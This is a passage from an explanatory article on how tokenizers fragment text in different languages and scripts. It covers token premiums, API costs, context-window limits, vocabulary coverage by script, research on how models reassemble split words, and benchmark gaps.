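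Greek averaged 3.09 tokens per word across six tokenizers, ranging from 2.29 in Llama 4 Maverick to 5.73 in Qwen3. Without Qwen3, the average is about 2.56. Greek has a long written tradition and plenty of text on the web, but no other major language uses its alphabet, so tokenizers have to learn Greek merges from Greek text.

Such differences depend more on how many of a tokenizer's merges are Cyrillic than on the size of its vocabulary. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 both have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, but the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" takes four tokens in Llama 3.3 and eight in DeepSeek-V3. It takes nine in Qwen3, which has a larger vocabulary of about 151,000.

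### Where the extra tokens come from

A token premium is the product of three ratios, each relative to English:

token premium = characters in the text × bytes per character × tokens per byte

The first ratio depends on the language and its spelling and the second on UTF-8. Only the third depends on the tokenizer, and it combines the effects of missing merges and of the rules that cut text before merging. The full results of Petrov and colleagues include premiums in characters and bytes as well as tokens, so dividing one by another gives all three ratios for GPT-4's tokenizer:

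| Language | Characters | Bytes per character | Tokens per byte | Token premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.64 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.34 | 2.74 | 2.05 | 1.91 |
| Bulgarian | 1.04 | 1.82 | 1.40 | 2.64 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 2.55 | 1.88 | 4.79 |
| Greek | 1.20 | 1.81 | 2.37 | 5.15 |
| Amharic | 0.67 | 2.57 | 4.47 | 7.68 |
| Khmer | 1.18 | 2.82 | 2.67 | 8.88 |
| Georgian | 1.10 | 2.68 | 3.34 | 9.85 |
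| Burmese | 1.24 | 2.83 | 3.33 | 11.70 |

Text length explains little of the gap in token counts for the rare scripts. Khmer needs only 18% more characters than English, and Amharic needs a third fewer. Chinese has a low token premium mainly because its texts are short.

Khmer and Burmese use about 2.8 times as many bytes per character as English. Even if GPT-4's tokenizer compressed Khmer bytes as well as English ones, Khmer would still need 3.33 times as many tokens as English for the same content. A tokenizer can compensate only with more or longer merges for Khmer than it needs for English.

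The tokens-per-byte column shows where this tokenizer lacks merges. Bulgarian and Greek take nearly the same number of bytes per character, but Bulgarian, which shares its alphabet with Russian, has a much lower ratio than Greek. Splitting rules can raise the ratio in Hindi, Khmer and Burmese, as they did in the Nepali experiments. They can't be the reason for the high ratios in Georgian and Amharic, because ordinary text in those languages has no combining marks. Those ratios must come mostly from missing merges.

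Missing merges have causes besides a shortage of data. To remove that shortage, Arnett and colleagues trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on a single language, for 97 languages. In their main comparison, they gave every tokenizer 300 megabytes of text and compared languages at the same vocabulary size. The number of tokens for the same content still varied widely between languages.

Of the properties tested to explain why token counts differ between languages, the best predictor was the overlap between the tokenizer's training text and the test sentences, which accounted for 24% of the variation. The length of the tokens used accounted for 17% and the proportion of spaces for 16%. Since most tokenizers don't merge across spaces, a language that divides the same content into more words has a higher minimum token count. Together the three factors explained only about 30% of the variation.

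The overlap may not be a cause. Arnett and colleagues retrained tokenizers for seven languages with high token counts, including Khmer and Burmese, on text that had parallel English versions, and the differences in token counts hardly changed. Vocabulary size and the ban on merging across spaces did affect them. Equal amounts of data would therefore not give every language equal token counts, though the large premiums for Odia and Santali in multilingual tokenizers depend mostly on which scripts the developer covered.

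### Price, speed and room for instructions

Companies that sell access to a model usually charge per token, so at a fixed price per token, the cost rises in proportion to the premium. Arimbur and colleagues estimate the cost of running a customer-support bot on GPT-4o for 100,000 chats a month, where each chat would use 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens in English. At November 2026 list prices, the bot would cost about $600 a month in English, $944 in Hindi and $3,004 in Odia. These estimates apply the premium to all the text, so a developer who keeps the bot's standing instructions in English would pay less. The choice of model can affect the cost more than the choice of language, as GPT-4o costs 16 times as much as Sarvam's largest model for the same English chats. Charging per character would shift the unfairness without removing it, because Burmese needs about four times as many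 characters as Cantonese for the same content.

Fragmented text also takes longer to process. Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa, an older model that processes text but doesn't generate it, and found that processing time rose roughly linearly with the number of tokens. Shan had nearly 19 times as many tokens as English but took only about twice as long, presumably because much of the time was fixed overhead. When a chatbot generates an answer, the time should be closer to proportional to the number of tokens, since it produces them one at a time.

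Every model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, including its own answer. If a language has a premium of 5, the window holds a fifth as much text in that language as in English. In 2023, when ChatGPT's window was 4,096 tokens, Ahia and colleagues tried to put worked examples of a summarization task into the prompt. For most of the test articles in Telugu and Amharic, not even one example fit. Examples generally improved ChatGPT's results in the languages where they fit. Ahia and colleagues therefore suspect that speakers of the excluded languages got worse results because the examples were missing, but they couldn't test this directly.

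The same limit applies to safety instructions. Suppose a developer shows a model examples of harmful requests with suitable refusals, and each example takes 200 tokens in English. Then 4,096 tokens would hold 20 examples in English. Given the premiums for GPT-4o's tokenizer, they would hold 13 in Hindi, 4 in Odia and 1 in Santali. With Qwen2.5's tokenizer, they would hold 4 in Hindi and 2 in Odia. Safety rules that take 1,000 tokens in English would take about 5,010 in Odia with GPT-4o's tokenizer, more than ChatGPT's entire window in 2023.

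Current context windows are much larger, so the examples would normally fit, but they would cost more and leave less room for the conversation. The developer could avoid the extra cost by leaving the rules and examples in English, but the model would then have to apply English instructions to a request in Odia. Automated moderation would still have to process the request in Odia. Petrov and colleagues worry that long token sequences could make moderation less reliable in languages like Odia, but they didn't measure this.

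## How have tokenizer vocabularies changed since GPT-2?

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, while Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 each have 262,144. Most languages now need fewer tokens to encode the same text. But a developer can double a vocabulary's size without adding any letters from a script such as Odia, and some scripts still have almost no tokens of their own.

### Vocabulary sizes by year

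*The Vocabulary Tax* (Singkul, 2026) groups open models on Hugging Face into families that share a tokenizer and compares how many tokens each family needs for the same sentences in Thai and English. The table combines these figures with vocabulary sizes from a University of New Mexico page on tokenizers and from *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*.

| Year | Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Token premium of Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
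| 2019 | GPT-2 | 50,257 | 8.29 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (cl100k_base) | 100,277 | 4.03 |
| 2023 | Llama 2 | 32,000 | 4.01 |
| 2023 | DeepSeek LLM | 102,400 | 7.51 |
| 2024 | Command R | 256,000 | 4.31 |
| 2024 | Llama 3 | 128,256 | 2.04 |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (o200k_base) | 200,019 | 1.84 |
| 2024 | Qwen2, later Qwen3 | 151,936 | 2.36 |
| 2024 | Mistral-Nemo (Tekken) | 131,072 | 2.21 |
| 2024 | Sarvam-1 | about 68,000 | – |
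| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | about 129,000 | – |
| 2025 | Gemma 3, later Gemma 4 | 262,144 | 1.53 |

Published sizes for the same vocabulary can differ slightly. Singkul lists cl100k_base with 100,256 tokens, presumably excluding the IDs OpenAI reserves for special tokens. Singkul also includes Qwen3.5 in its label for the Qwen family, but elsewhere lists it among the tokenizers not covered, so the figure is reliable only up to Qwen3.

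The Thai premium has dropped each time OpenAI doubled its tokenizer vocabulary. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) found similar progress in other scripts, with recent tokenizers fitting up to 5.7 times as many bytes of Khmer into a token as GPT-2's. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) reports that GPT-2 used 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English, while Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 used less than four times as many. Both ratios are unreliable as comparisons with English because Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, but the newer tokenizers do split Japanese into fewer tokens.

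Vocabulary size is a poor guide to how well different developers' tokenizers handle a script. Cohere's Command R has a vocabulary twice the size of Llama 3's but needs about twice as many tokens for Thai text. DeepSeek LLM has a vocabulary three times the size of Llama 2's but does much worse. Large multilingual vocabularies are at least as old as GPT-2. Facebook released XLM-R in the same year, with a vocabulary of 250,048 tokens and a Thai premium of only 1.06.

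Anyone can count the vocabulary of an open model, including 2026 releases such as GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, because the tokenizer comes with it. Singkul hadn't yet included those releases. Closed models such as GPT-6, Claude and Gemini 4 come without a tokenizer file, so outsiders can inspect their vocabularies only if the developer publishes them separately. OpenAI did this with o200k_base, which it also used for o1 and GPT-5. Outsiders may be able to tell from a company's bill how many tokens a Khmer sentence takes, but not which Khmer tokens exist. Alqahtani and colleagues complain that developers often document a tokenizer's design poorly even when they release it.

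### Who gained from GPT-4o's tokenizer?

In May 2024, OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) announced the change from cl100k_base to o200k_base with token counts for a short greeting in 20 languages. These are twelve of them, with the premiums worked out from the counts:

| Language | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reduction | Premium before | Premium after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | 4.4 times | 5.37 | 1.38 |
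| Telugu | 159 | 45 | 3.5 times | 5.89 | 1.88 |
| Tamil | 116 | 35 | 3.3 times | 4.30 | 1.46 |
| Marathi | 96 | 33 | 2.9 times | 3.56 | 1.38 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 2.9 times | 3.33 | 1.29 |
| Urdu | 82 | 33 | 2.5 times | 3.04 | 1.38 |
| Arabic | 53 | 26 | 2.0 times | 1.96 | 1.08 |
| Russian | 39 | 23 | 1.7 times | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| Korean | 45 | 27 | 1.7 times | 1.67 | 1.13 |
| Chinese | 34 | 24 | 1.4 times | 1.26 | 1.00 |
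| French | 31 | 28 | 1.1 times | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| English | 27 | 24 | 1.1 times | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Indian scripts gained the most, but vocabulary size probably explains only part of their gains. GPT-4o's new pre-tokenization pattern, which keeps vowel signs with their letters, probably helped too. The pattern makes almost no difference to Russian, Korean or ordinary Arabic and Urdu text, so the gains of 1.7 to 2.5 times there must come mainly from new merges.

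Using one greeting also understates the remaining gap. Hindi's premium is 1.29 for the greeting but 1.57 for the longer parallel texts that Arimbur and colleagues used. None of the 20 languages uses the Odia, Khmer, Lao, Burmese or Ge'ez script (Amharic and Tigrinya use Ge'ez). Odia's premium fell from about 12.5 with GPT-4's tokenizer to 5.0 with GPT-4o's, but Odia still needs five times as many tokens as English, which is more than Hindi needed before the change.

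In Microsoft's comparison of longer texts in Indian languages, Malayalam dropped from 4,775 tokens to 957, a fivefold reduction, and Kannada from 3,681 to 766. (Microsoft gives Malayalam an "improvement factor" of 3.99 because it subtracts one from the ratio.) Kashmiri needed only 37.7% fewer tokens, and Manipuri didn't improve at all. People write Manipuri in either the Bengali script or its own script, Meetei Mayek. The Manipuri text was probably in Meetei Mayek, since GPT-4o's tokenizer handles Bengali fairly well.

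### Counting a vocabulary by script

To find out which scripts a vocabulary covers, a program converts each token back into characters and looks up the script Unicode assigns to each character. Unicode classes spaces, digits and most punctuation as "Common", and some combining marks as "Inherited", so the program ignores these. If the remaining characters all belong to one script, the token counts towards that script. For example, a token made of a space and two Khmer letters counts towards Khmer.

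Counting tokens by script misses tokens that hold only part of a character. The program can't assign a script to the token E1 9E, for example, but all the code points that begin with those two bytes are Khmer, so the token is useful only for Khmer. A script with no tokens in such a count may still have fragments that let the tokenizer encode a character in two tokens instead of three.

*GlotScript* (2023), which introduced a tool for identifying scripts, found 18 scripts in GPT-4's vocabulary and 66 in the vocabulary of mT5, an older multilingual model from Google, though many of mT5's scripts have very few tokens. Together, the ten vocabularies in the study contained 92 scripts, just over half of those in Unicode.

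Token counts for individual scripts vary just as widely. *NusaAksara* (2025), a benchmark for Indonesian scripts, examined a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, which included 2,279 for Burmese, 1,976 for Khmer, 1,412 for Lao and 3 for Ol Chiki, the script of Santali. *Adapting TrOCR for Printed Tigrinya Text Recognition* (2026) found no Ge'ez characters among RoBERTa's 50,265 tokens. Mistral's Tekken has 1,569 tokens for Devanagari, 920 for Telugu, 204 for Gujarati and none for Odia, according to *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*.

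Singkul doesn't give counts by script but does report how much storage a user would save by deleting all rows for unneeded scripts from Gemma 4 E2B, a small version of Gemma 4. Keeping only Latin saves 1.97 gigabytes. Keeping Latin and Thai saves 1.93 and deletes 91,870 rows, so each row takes about 21 kilobytes. The difference between two savings then gives a rough count for a script:

| Script | Saving if kept with Latin (GB) | Estimated tokens |
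|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | 1.69 | 13,000 |
| Bengali | 1.77 | 10,000 |
| Arabic | 1.80 | 8,000 |
| Tamil | 1.89 | 4,000 |
| Thai | 1.93 | 2,000 |
| Khmer, Burmese, Ge'ez | 1.96 | at most 1,000 each |
| Lao | 1.97 | fewer than 500 |

Because Singkul rounds to a hundredth of a gigabyte, each estimate could be off by about 500 tokens. Even so, the vocabulary in *NusaAksara* clearly has more Lao tokens than Gemma 4's, although the two vocabularies are almost the same size.

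There seem to be no published counts for Tibetan, N'Ko or Thaana. N'Ko, a West African script, and Thaana, the script of the Maldives, take two bytes per character in UTF-8, so each character needs at most two tokens even if the vocabulary has none for that script. Tibetan can need three. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared the token cost of 169 scripts in four tokenizers and found that the scripts formed two groups instead of a continuous range, one whose characters tend to have their own tokens and one whose characters tend to break into bytes.

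Odia shows how much a small number of tokens can achieve:

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Odia tokens | Tokens per Odia word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tekken | 131,072 | 0 | 18.18 |
| o200k_base | 200,019 | about 60 | 6.79 |
| BrahmicTokenizer-131K | 131,072 | 725 | 4.13 |

The figure of 60 is an inference. BrahmicTokenizer-131K is a modified version of o200k_base, and its developer added 663 of its 725 Odia tokens, so at most 62 came from OpenAI. o200k_base must have some Odia tokens, because it couldn't reach 6.79 tokens per word without them, although the paper's abstract describes all 725 as additions. Sixty tokens are enough for the common letters and vowel signs, so most characters go from three tokens to one, and the number of tokens per word drops by nearly the same factor. The next 660 tokens, which cover syllables and parts of words, bring a smaller improvement.

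The paper's counts for other scripts in o200k_base are less reliable. It lists nine scripts whose removal was supposed to shrink the vocabulary from 200,019 tokens to 131,072. That would require deleting 68,947 tokens, but the counts for the nine scripts add up to only 38,345.

### Why a larger vocabulary can miss a script

A larger vocabulary lets BPE merge rarer pairs into tokens, but most of the added pairs still come from the languages that dominate the tokenizer's training text. If a token's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, as a word's is in many languages, doubling the vocabulary would halve the frequency a pair needs to be merged. Doubling the share of Lao in the training text would help Lao just as much, because every Lao pair would occur twice as often. If a script had only a thousandth of the text needed for its pairs to be merged, the vocabulary would have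 to be a thousand times larger to include them.

*Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) describes byte-level tokenizers trained on six languages and tested on others, including Lao and Amharic. The average Lao sentence took 343 tokens with a vocabulary of 16,000, 342 with 32,000, and 256 with 64,000. A single merge of the two bytes that begin most Lao letters could account for most of that drop. The average Amharic sentence shortened more steadily, from 219 tokens to 203 and then 164.

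Commercial vocabularies show the same pattern. Llama 3.1's tokenizer has about 28,000 more tokens than GPT-4's, but *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports a premium of 9.68 for Amharic with both. The premium falls to 3.05 with Llama 4 and 2.47 with Gemma 4, but is 6.37 with BLOOM, an older multilingual model with a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. These figures are best compared only with each other, because they are higher than those of Petrov and colleagues, who found 7.68 for GPT-4's tokenizer. According to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026), the tokenizers of MiniMax and MiniCPM5, two Chinese model families, still break every Lao and Burmese character into bytes.

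Vocabularies also do not allocate tokens according to the number of speakers. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) examined TinyLlama, a small model that uses Llama 2's vocabulary. That vocabulary covers 28% of the characters in Malayalam's script but only 1% of those in Telugu's, although Telugu has more speakers. It covers no Odia characters, so 93.6% of the tokens it uses for Odia text are raw bytes, and the rest are spaces, digits and punctuation.

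Reusing a tokenizer can undo earlier progress. In 2024 the Indian company Sarvam released Sarvam-1, whose vocabulary of 68,000 tokens is 73% Indian scripts and needs 2.33 tokens per Odia word. In 2025 it released Sarvam-m, which uses Mistral's Tekken tokenizer and therefore has no Odia tokens. Sarvam-m's vocabulary is almost twice as large as Sarvam-1's, but it needs 18.18 tokens per Odia word. The later Sarvam-30B has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens and needs 1.97 per Odia word. It has 51,474 tokens for Indian scripts, hardly more than Sarvam-1's 49,707. Most of the added tokens cover English, European languages and other text, where Sarvam-1 was weak.

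Languages compete for space in a vocabulary. *Tokka-Bench* found that text in an average language uses 16.8% of GPT-2's vocabulary and 5.3% of Gemma 3's, or about 8,400 and 13,900 tokens. Gemma 3's vocabulary is five times as large but gives an average language only 1.6 times as many tokens. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* describes a version that still needed more tokens than GPT-4o's for 44 languages. The paper reports an attempt to fix this by tripling the amount of text from those languages, and concludes that at a fixed vocabulary size, each language's gain comes at the expense of another. A version with 524,288 tokens did better than GPT-4o's on 203 of the 204 languages.

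### What extra tokens cost

Each token adds a row to the model's table of vectors, and the number of values in that row is the model's width. To calculate the probability of each possible next token, the model also needs a matrix with one row per token. Some models use the same matrix for both purposes, but many have two. For 100,000 additional tokens in a model with a width of 4,096 and separate matrices:

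100,000 tokens × 4,096 values × 2 matrices = 819,200,000 parameters

The smallest versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 both have a width of 4,096 and use separate matrices for input and output embeddings. Increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 to 128,256 tokens therefore added about 789 million parameters, a large part of the difference between a 7-billion and an 8-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per parameter, these take about 1.6 gigabytes. Sharing one matrix for input and output would halve that.

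Tables indexed by the vocabulary take up little of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but they can take up most of a small one. Singkul found that they account for a median of 13.1% of storage across the open models in the census, and 41.2% in those with fewer than 0.5 billion parameters. In Gemma 4 E2B, which has additional tables for each layer, they hold 2.75 billion of the model's 5.12 billion parameters. Large vocabularies also slow generation, because the model calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary each time it generates one. Singkul cites work by the company SqueezeBits that reduced Gemma 3 1B's response time by 15 to 21% by removing unused tokens.

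Users of rare scripts can end up with both a larger model and fragmented text. Someone who needs only Khmer and English still has to download Gemma 4 E2B's rows for other scripts, which take up 1.96 gigabytes, nearly a fifth of the model. The vocabulary has at most about 1,000 Khmer tokens.

Basic coverage of a script would add very few parameters to a model. The Tigrinya project added all 230 Ge'ez characters in its training data to RoBERTa's vocabulary, one token each. In a model with a width of 4,096 and separate input and output embedding matrices, 230 tokens take 1.9 million parameters, and the 725 Odia tokens of BrahmicTokenizer-131K take 5.9 million. Good compression for every language takes far more. The vocabulary of 524,288 tokens that outperformed GPT-4o's on 203 languages would need 4.3 billion parameters in the same model.

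## How does a model understand words that arrive in fragments?

A model that receives "unhappiness" as "un", "h" and "appiness" can still answer questions about unhappiness, because its early layers combine the pieces into a representation of the whole word. Researchers call this detokenization and have studied it mostly in English, where tokenizers keep most words whole and usually cut the others into two or three pieces. For scripts such as Odia or Khmer, most of the evidence comes from comparing test scores between languages, and those scores also depend on how much text in each language the model was trained on.

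### How the pieces of a word come together

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term "detokenization" to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. They noticed that the first layers of a model they had trained helped combine a word's several tokens into a single "semantic representation".

Each layer of a model has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Information moves only forwards, so in "unhappiness" the vector for "un" can't include anything from "appiness". The model therefore can't combine information from all of a word's pieces before the word's last token.

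*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren et al., 2024) traced how Llama 2 7B combines the tokens of a word. In the first two or three layers, the word's last token attends heavily to the tokens just before it. In later layers, its attention to them drops by up to 90%. Meanwhile, the feedforward networks add information about the whole word to the last token's vector.

To test whether these additions matter, the researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted any addition that resembled the whole word. This affected only about 5% of layers. The share of words they could identify from the last token's vector fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random additions had little or no effect.

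They also tested whether the model can use the combined vector as a word. They gave it a word that its tokenizer splits, together with the 100 tokens before it in the original text, and recorded the vector at the word's last token after every layer. Then they ran the model again on the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the recorded vector in place of X. The second prompt contains none of the word's tokens, so the model can repeat the word only if that one vector identifies it.

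With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model repeated the word correctly in 64% of cases. It did not repeat 22.6% of the words correctly with a vector from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model has an internal lexicon larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary, and that these words may be missing from it.

Another test used nonsense words made by shuffling the tokens of 10,000 English words. A simple classifier could tell real words from nonsense with 89% accuracy from the last token's vector in a middle layer, but with only 61% accuracy from the second-to-last token's vector. The model therefore seems to recognize a word when it reaches the end, rather than just noticing that the tokens often occur together.

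Later work disputes the idea that models look words up in a lexicon. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, gradually strengthened and weakened the output of one early feedforward network. The quality of the combined vector changed smoothly, without the jump they would expect if the network either found a stored word or didn't. A lexicon can hold only words the model has met often enough to store, but a network that composes words from their parts might also handle rare or new ones.

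### From prefix to word

Models also build up longer words in stages. Mehta and colleagues repeated the copying test at every token of a word instead of only the last. In their example, the tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". After the first layer, the vector at "ay" represents "Lay", and the model can repeat that prefix. After the fifth layer, the vector at "la" represents the whole name. They call this subword detokenization and found it in several languages, including English and Gujarati.

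The researchers used the combined vectors as starting values for new vocabulary entries, and the results give some indirect evidence of where detokenization works. With Qwen3, these vectors were generally better starting values than those from simpler methods in languages with non-Latin scripts, including low-resource ones. They did poorly in languages that Qwen3 doesn't officially support, which the researchers attribute to weaker activations.

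Comparing the two groups of languages helps separate the effect of fragmentation from the effect of training. Odia, Burmese and Gujarati have token premiums between 6.8 and 9.8 with this tokenizer, and the method worked for them. Scottish Gaelic and Southern Sotho use Latin script and have premiums of only 2.4 and 2.2, but the method did badly because Qwen3 had probably seen little of either language. A model can apparently learn to assemble words from very small pieces if it is trained on enough text in the language. This evidence is indirect because it comes from how well the new entries performed after some further training.

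Among four versions of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, the larger models generally saved more tokens by detokenizing words and prefixes, but the 4-billion-parameter version did worse than its size would suggest. For about half of the sampled Gujarati words and 30% of the sampled Odia words, it started at some layer to write reasoning or instructions instead of repeating the word. The 2-billion-parameter version never did this. A failed copying test therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the word, and the 22.6% of words that Llama 2 never repeated may include some that it could represent.

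### What detokenization costs, and where it fails

To measure how well a model reassembles a word, Busigin and Pinter took English words that have their own token and split them into pieces. They then compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the unsplit word, both taken near the end of the network. A similarity of 1 would mean that the two vectors point in the same direction.

| Split | Similarity to the unsplit word |
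|---|---|
| fo + lder | 0.94 |
| po + or | 0.91 |
| fo + od | 0.51 |
| err + or | 0.48 |

When the similarity is higher, the model is also more likely to predict the same next token as it does for the unsplit word. Its most likely next token was the same for 78% of splits in the fifth with the highest similarity, but only 24% in the lowest fifth.

A model can misread the word "advanced" depending on how it is split. When it is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model gives sensible continuations such as "technology". When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model continues with "raft" and "iet", as if the final "d" had begun the word "draft" or "diet". Both splits have two tokens, so the error depends on where the word is split as well as on the number of tokens. Khmer and Burmese might be more prone to this error because they have no spaces to show where a word begins, but the experiments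 covered only English.

Busigin and Pinter located the first step of the process by swapping activations between two split words that end in the same token. They took the attention output at the second token of "po + or" in the model's second layer and inserted it at the same place while the model processed "err + or". The final vector then resembled "poor" instead of "error". Across about 6,400 such pairs, this swap closed 53% of the gap in similarity to the other word. It closed only 6% in ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", where the two words don't need to be joined.

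Words split into more tokens need only a few more layers to process. In a 32-layer model, the last token of a two-token word has most of the necessary information by layer 2, compared with layer 5 for a three-token word and layer 6 for a six-token word. Going from two tokens to three adds three layers because the first token is now further from the last. After that, the tokens in the middle pass information along in parallel, and each additional token adds less than one layer.

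If the number of layers needed to assemble a word kept rising as it does between three and six tokens, a model would need until about layer 9 to assemble the Khmer word ខ្មែរ from its fifteen single-byte tokens. It could take longer, because the byte E1, which starts every Khmer character, narrows down the word much less than an English fragment such as "lder" does. Layers that are still assembling a word can't yet work with the whole word, which would matter most in small models with few layers.

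All twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested used the same two steps, copying by attention and combining by a feedforward network. The number of layers this took depended on how a model represents token positions. Models that encode relative distance by rotating vectors, as Llama does, needed one to five layers. Older designs that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten.

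A simple linear test of the vector can predict as early as layer 2 whether the model will combine a split word's fragments correctly. The test ranked a correctly combined word above a failed one 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% for words in Wikipedia sentences. Software could in principle use such a test to flag badly combined words before the model answers.

Detokenization can lose some information even when it mostly works. Kaplan and colleagues asked Llama 2 for the capitals of countries whose names are single tokens. It answered 95% correctly with the names whole and 88% with the names split in two. Busigin and Pinter's method can't measure words that always take several tokens, because there is no unsplit version to compare them with. Those words matter most for rare scripts, and with Mistral's Tekken tokenizer they include every word in Odia. The copying test works on such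 words, but Kaplan and colleagues used it mainly on English.

### Do languages with more tokens score lower?

Comparisons between languages usually find that accuracy falls as fertility, the number of tokens per word, rises. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 16 African languages. The questions cover five subjects, from elementary mathematics to international law. For each of ten models and each subject, the researchers fitted a straight line relating accuracy to fertility across the languages, for a total of 50 regressions.

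All 50 lines slope downwards. Of these slopes, 24 are statistically significant (p < 0.05), and 12 remain significant after a correction for the number of tests. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters has the steepest slope, on microeconomics, where a language that takes one more token per word scores 18.5 percentage points lower on average. Fertility accounts for 48% of the variation in accuracy between languages in that case. On questions about global facts, no slope is significant after the correction, and the slope for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 is almost zero.

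The 50 regressions aren't independent, so the agreement among their slopes is weaker evidence than it seems. They use the same few languages and questions, so anything that makes a language difficult for one model will probably make it difficult for the others. Lundin and colleagues warn that when a language has little training text, its fertility tends to be high and the model tends to learn it poorly, and they don't separate the two. Grammar also raises fertility, since Zulu expresses in one word what takes several in English.

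DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3 with essentially the same vocabulary, so comparing the two keeps the tokenizer nearly constant. V3 scores 34.4 points lower in the African languages than in English, while R1's gap is 22.9 points. Better training thus removed a third of the gap without reducing the number of tokens. The rest could come from fragmentation, scarce data or both.

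Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Script Fragmentation and Format*, translated eight English benchmarks into Bengali and gave both versions to ten open models. A judging model gave their answers an average score of 0.79 in English and 0.63 in Bengali.

The ten models use only four vocabularies between them, and these cut Bengali very differently. An average word takes 7.9 tokens with Llama 3's tokenizer and 4.0 with Tekken. In three of the vocabularies, the average token covers less than one Bengali character. If fragmentation were the main cause of the gap, models with the same tokenizer should have similar gaps, but they don't:

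| Model | Tokenizer | Gap between English and Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Llama 3 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Llama 3 | 0.100 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2 | 0.303 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Qwen2 | 0.089 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | Tekken | 0.125 |

Large models do much better than small ones with the same fragments. Mistral Small splits text into about half as many tokens as the large Llama model but has a slightly bigger gap, although it's also a smaller model. Overall, fragmentation correlates only weakly with the scores (r = −0.23), and Bhowmik and colleagues explicitly decline to call it the driver of the gap, treating it instead as a matter of cost.

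Their results also show how scoring can distort such comparisons. The prompts told the models to answer in a fixed format, and exact matching counted any other format as wrong. The largest DeepSeek-R1 model they tested was 0.18 better in Bengali than in English under exact matching, but 0.06 worse when the judging model graded the answers regardless of format. The judging model is also imperfect, and nobody checked the machine-translated questions one by one, so some of the remaining gap could come from poor translations.

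Training models that differ only in their tokenizer is a cleaner way to isolate its effect. *TokEval* did this with tokenizers that differed in training text, pre-tokenization and algorithm. Statistical measures of how a tokenizer distributes text over its vocabulary correlated well with how accurately the trained model predicted text, with rank correlations of up to 0.80. Task accuracy was related instead to structural properties, such as how the tokenizer treats digits and line breaks.

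The earlier experiments that *TokEval* cites disagree about how much simple token counts matter. In one set of models that differed only in their tokenizers, the choice of tokenizer affected performance considerably, but fertility (the average number of tokens per word) didn't reliably predict the effect. In another experiment, replacing a multilingual tokenizer with one built for a single language improved results in nearly all tasks and languages. The tokenizer mattered about as much as the language's share of the training data. This second result is the strongest evidence here that the tokenizer itself matters, though a tokenizer built for one language differs from a multilingual one in more than its token count.

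For a language that the model has hardly seen, plain bytes could work better than rare merges, even though they produce more tokens. A merge that rarely occurs in training leaves its token with a poorly trained vector, as Land and Bartolo found for many vocabularies. Single bytes occur much more often, including in other languages that share them.

### Changing only the cuts

Researchers can also split the same text into different tokens for the same model. A vocabulary usually allows many ways to write a word. For example, " cat" may be one token, or " c" and "at", or a space and three letters. The tokenizer always chooses the same one, so the model has almost never seen the others. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on English questions from 20 benchmarks, with the text split randomly into smaller tokens than usual and then into single characters.

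Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, extended the method to 27 languages and six tasks. This is how much of their usual accuracy the models kept in the two studies:

| Model | Languages | Random cuts | One token per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | English | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | English | 87.7% | 79.4% |
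| OLMo 2, 7 billion | English | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 27 languages | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 27 languages | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 27 languages | 76.2% | 59.0% |

The percentages of accuracy kept somewhat overstate how well a model understands fragmented words, because it can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. On one set of science questions, OLMo 2 fell from 77.0% correct to 32.4% when each character was a token. It kept 42% of its original accuracy, but guessing among the four options would have gotten 25% of the questions correct.

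Splitting text into smaller pieces sometimes helps. Llama 3.1 counted letters more accurately when it received words letter by letter (73.5% against 66.5%). Its accuracy in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped in threes from the right, as people write them, instead of from the left.

Zheng and colleagues found that models acquire this robustness in instruction training, when they learn to answer requests. Before this training, a model that received text letter by letter produced sentences such as "I aam glade tio hear". It apparently understood some of the question but treated the unusual splits as misspellings and imitated them. After instruction training, models still seem to detect misspellings but no longer copy the style of the request.

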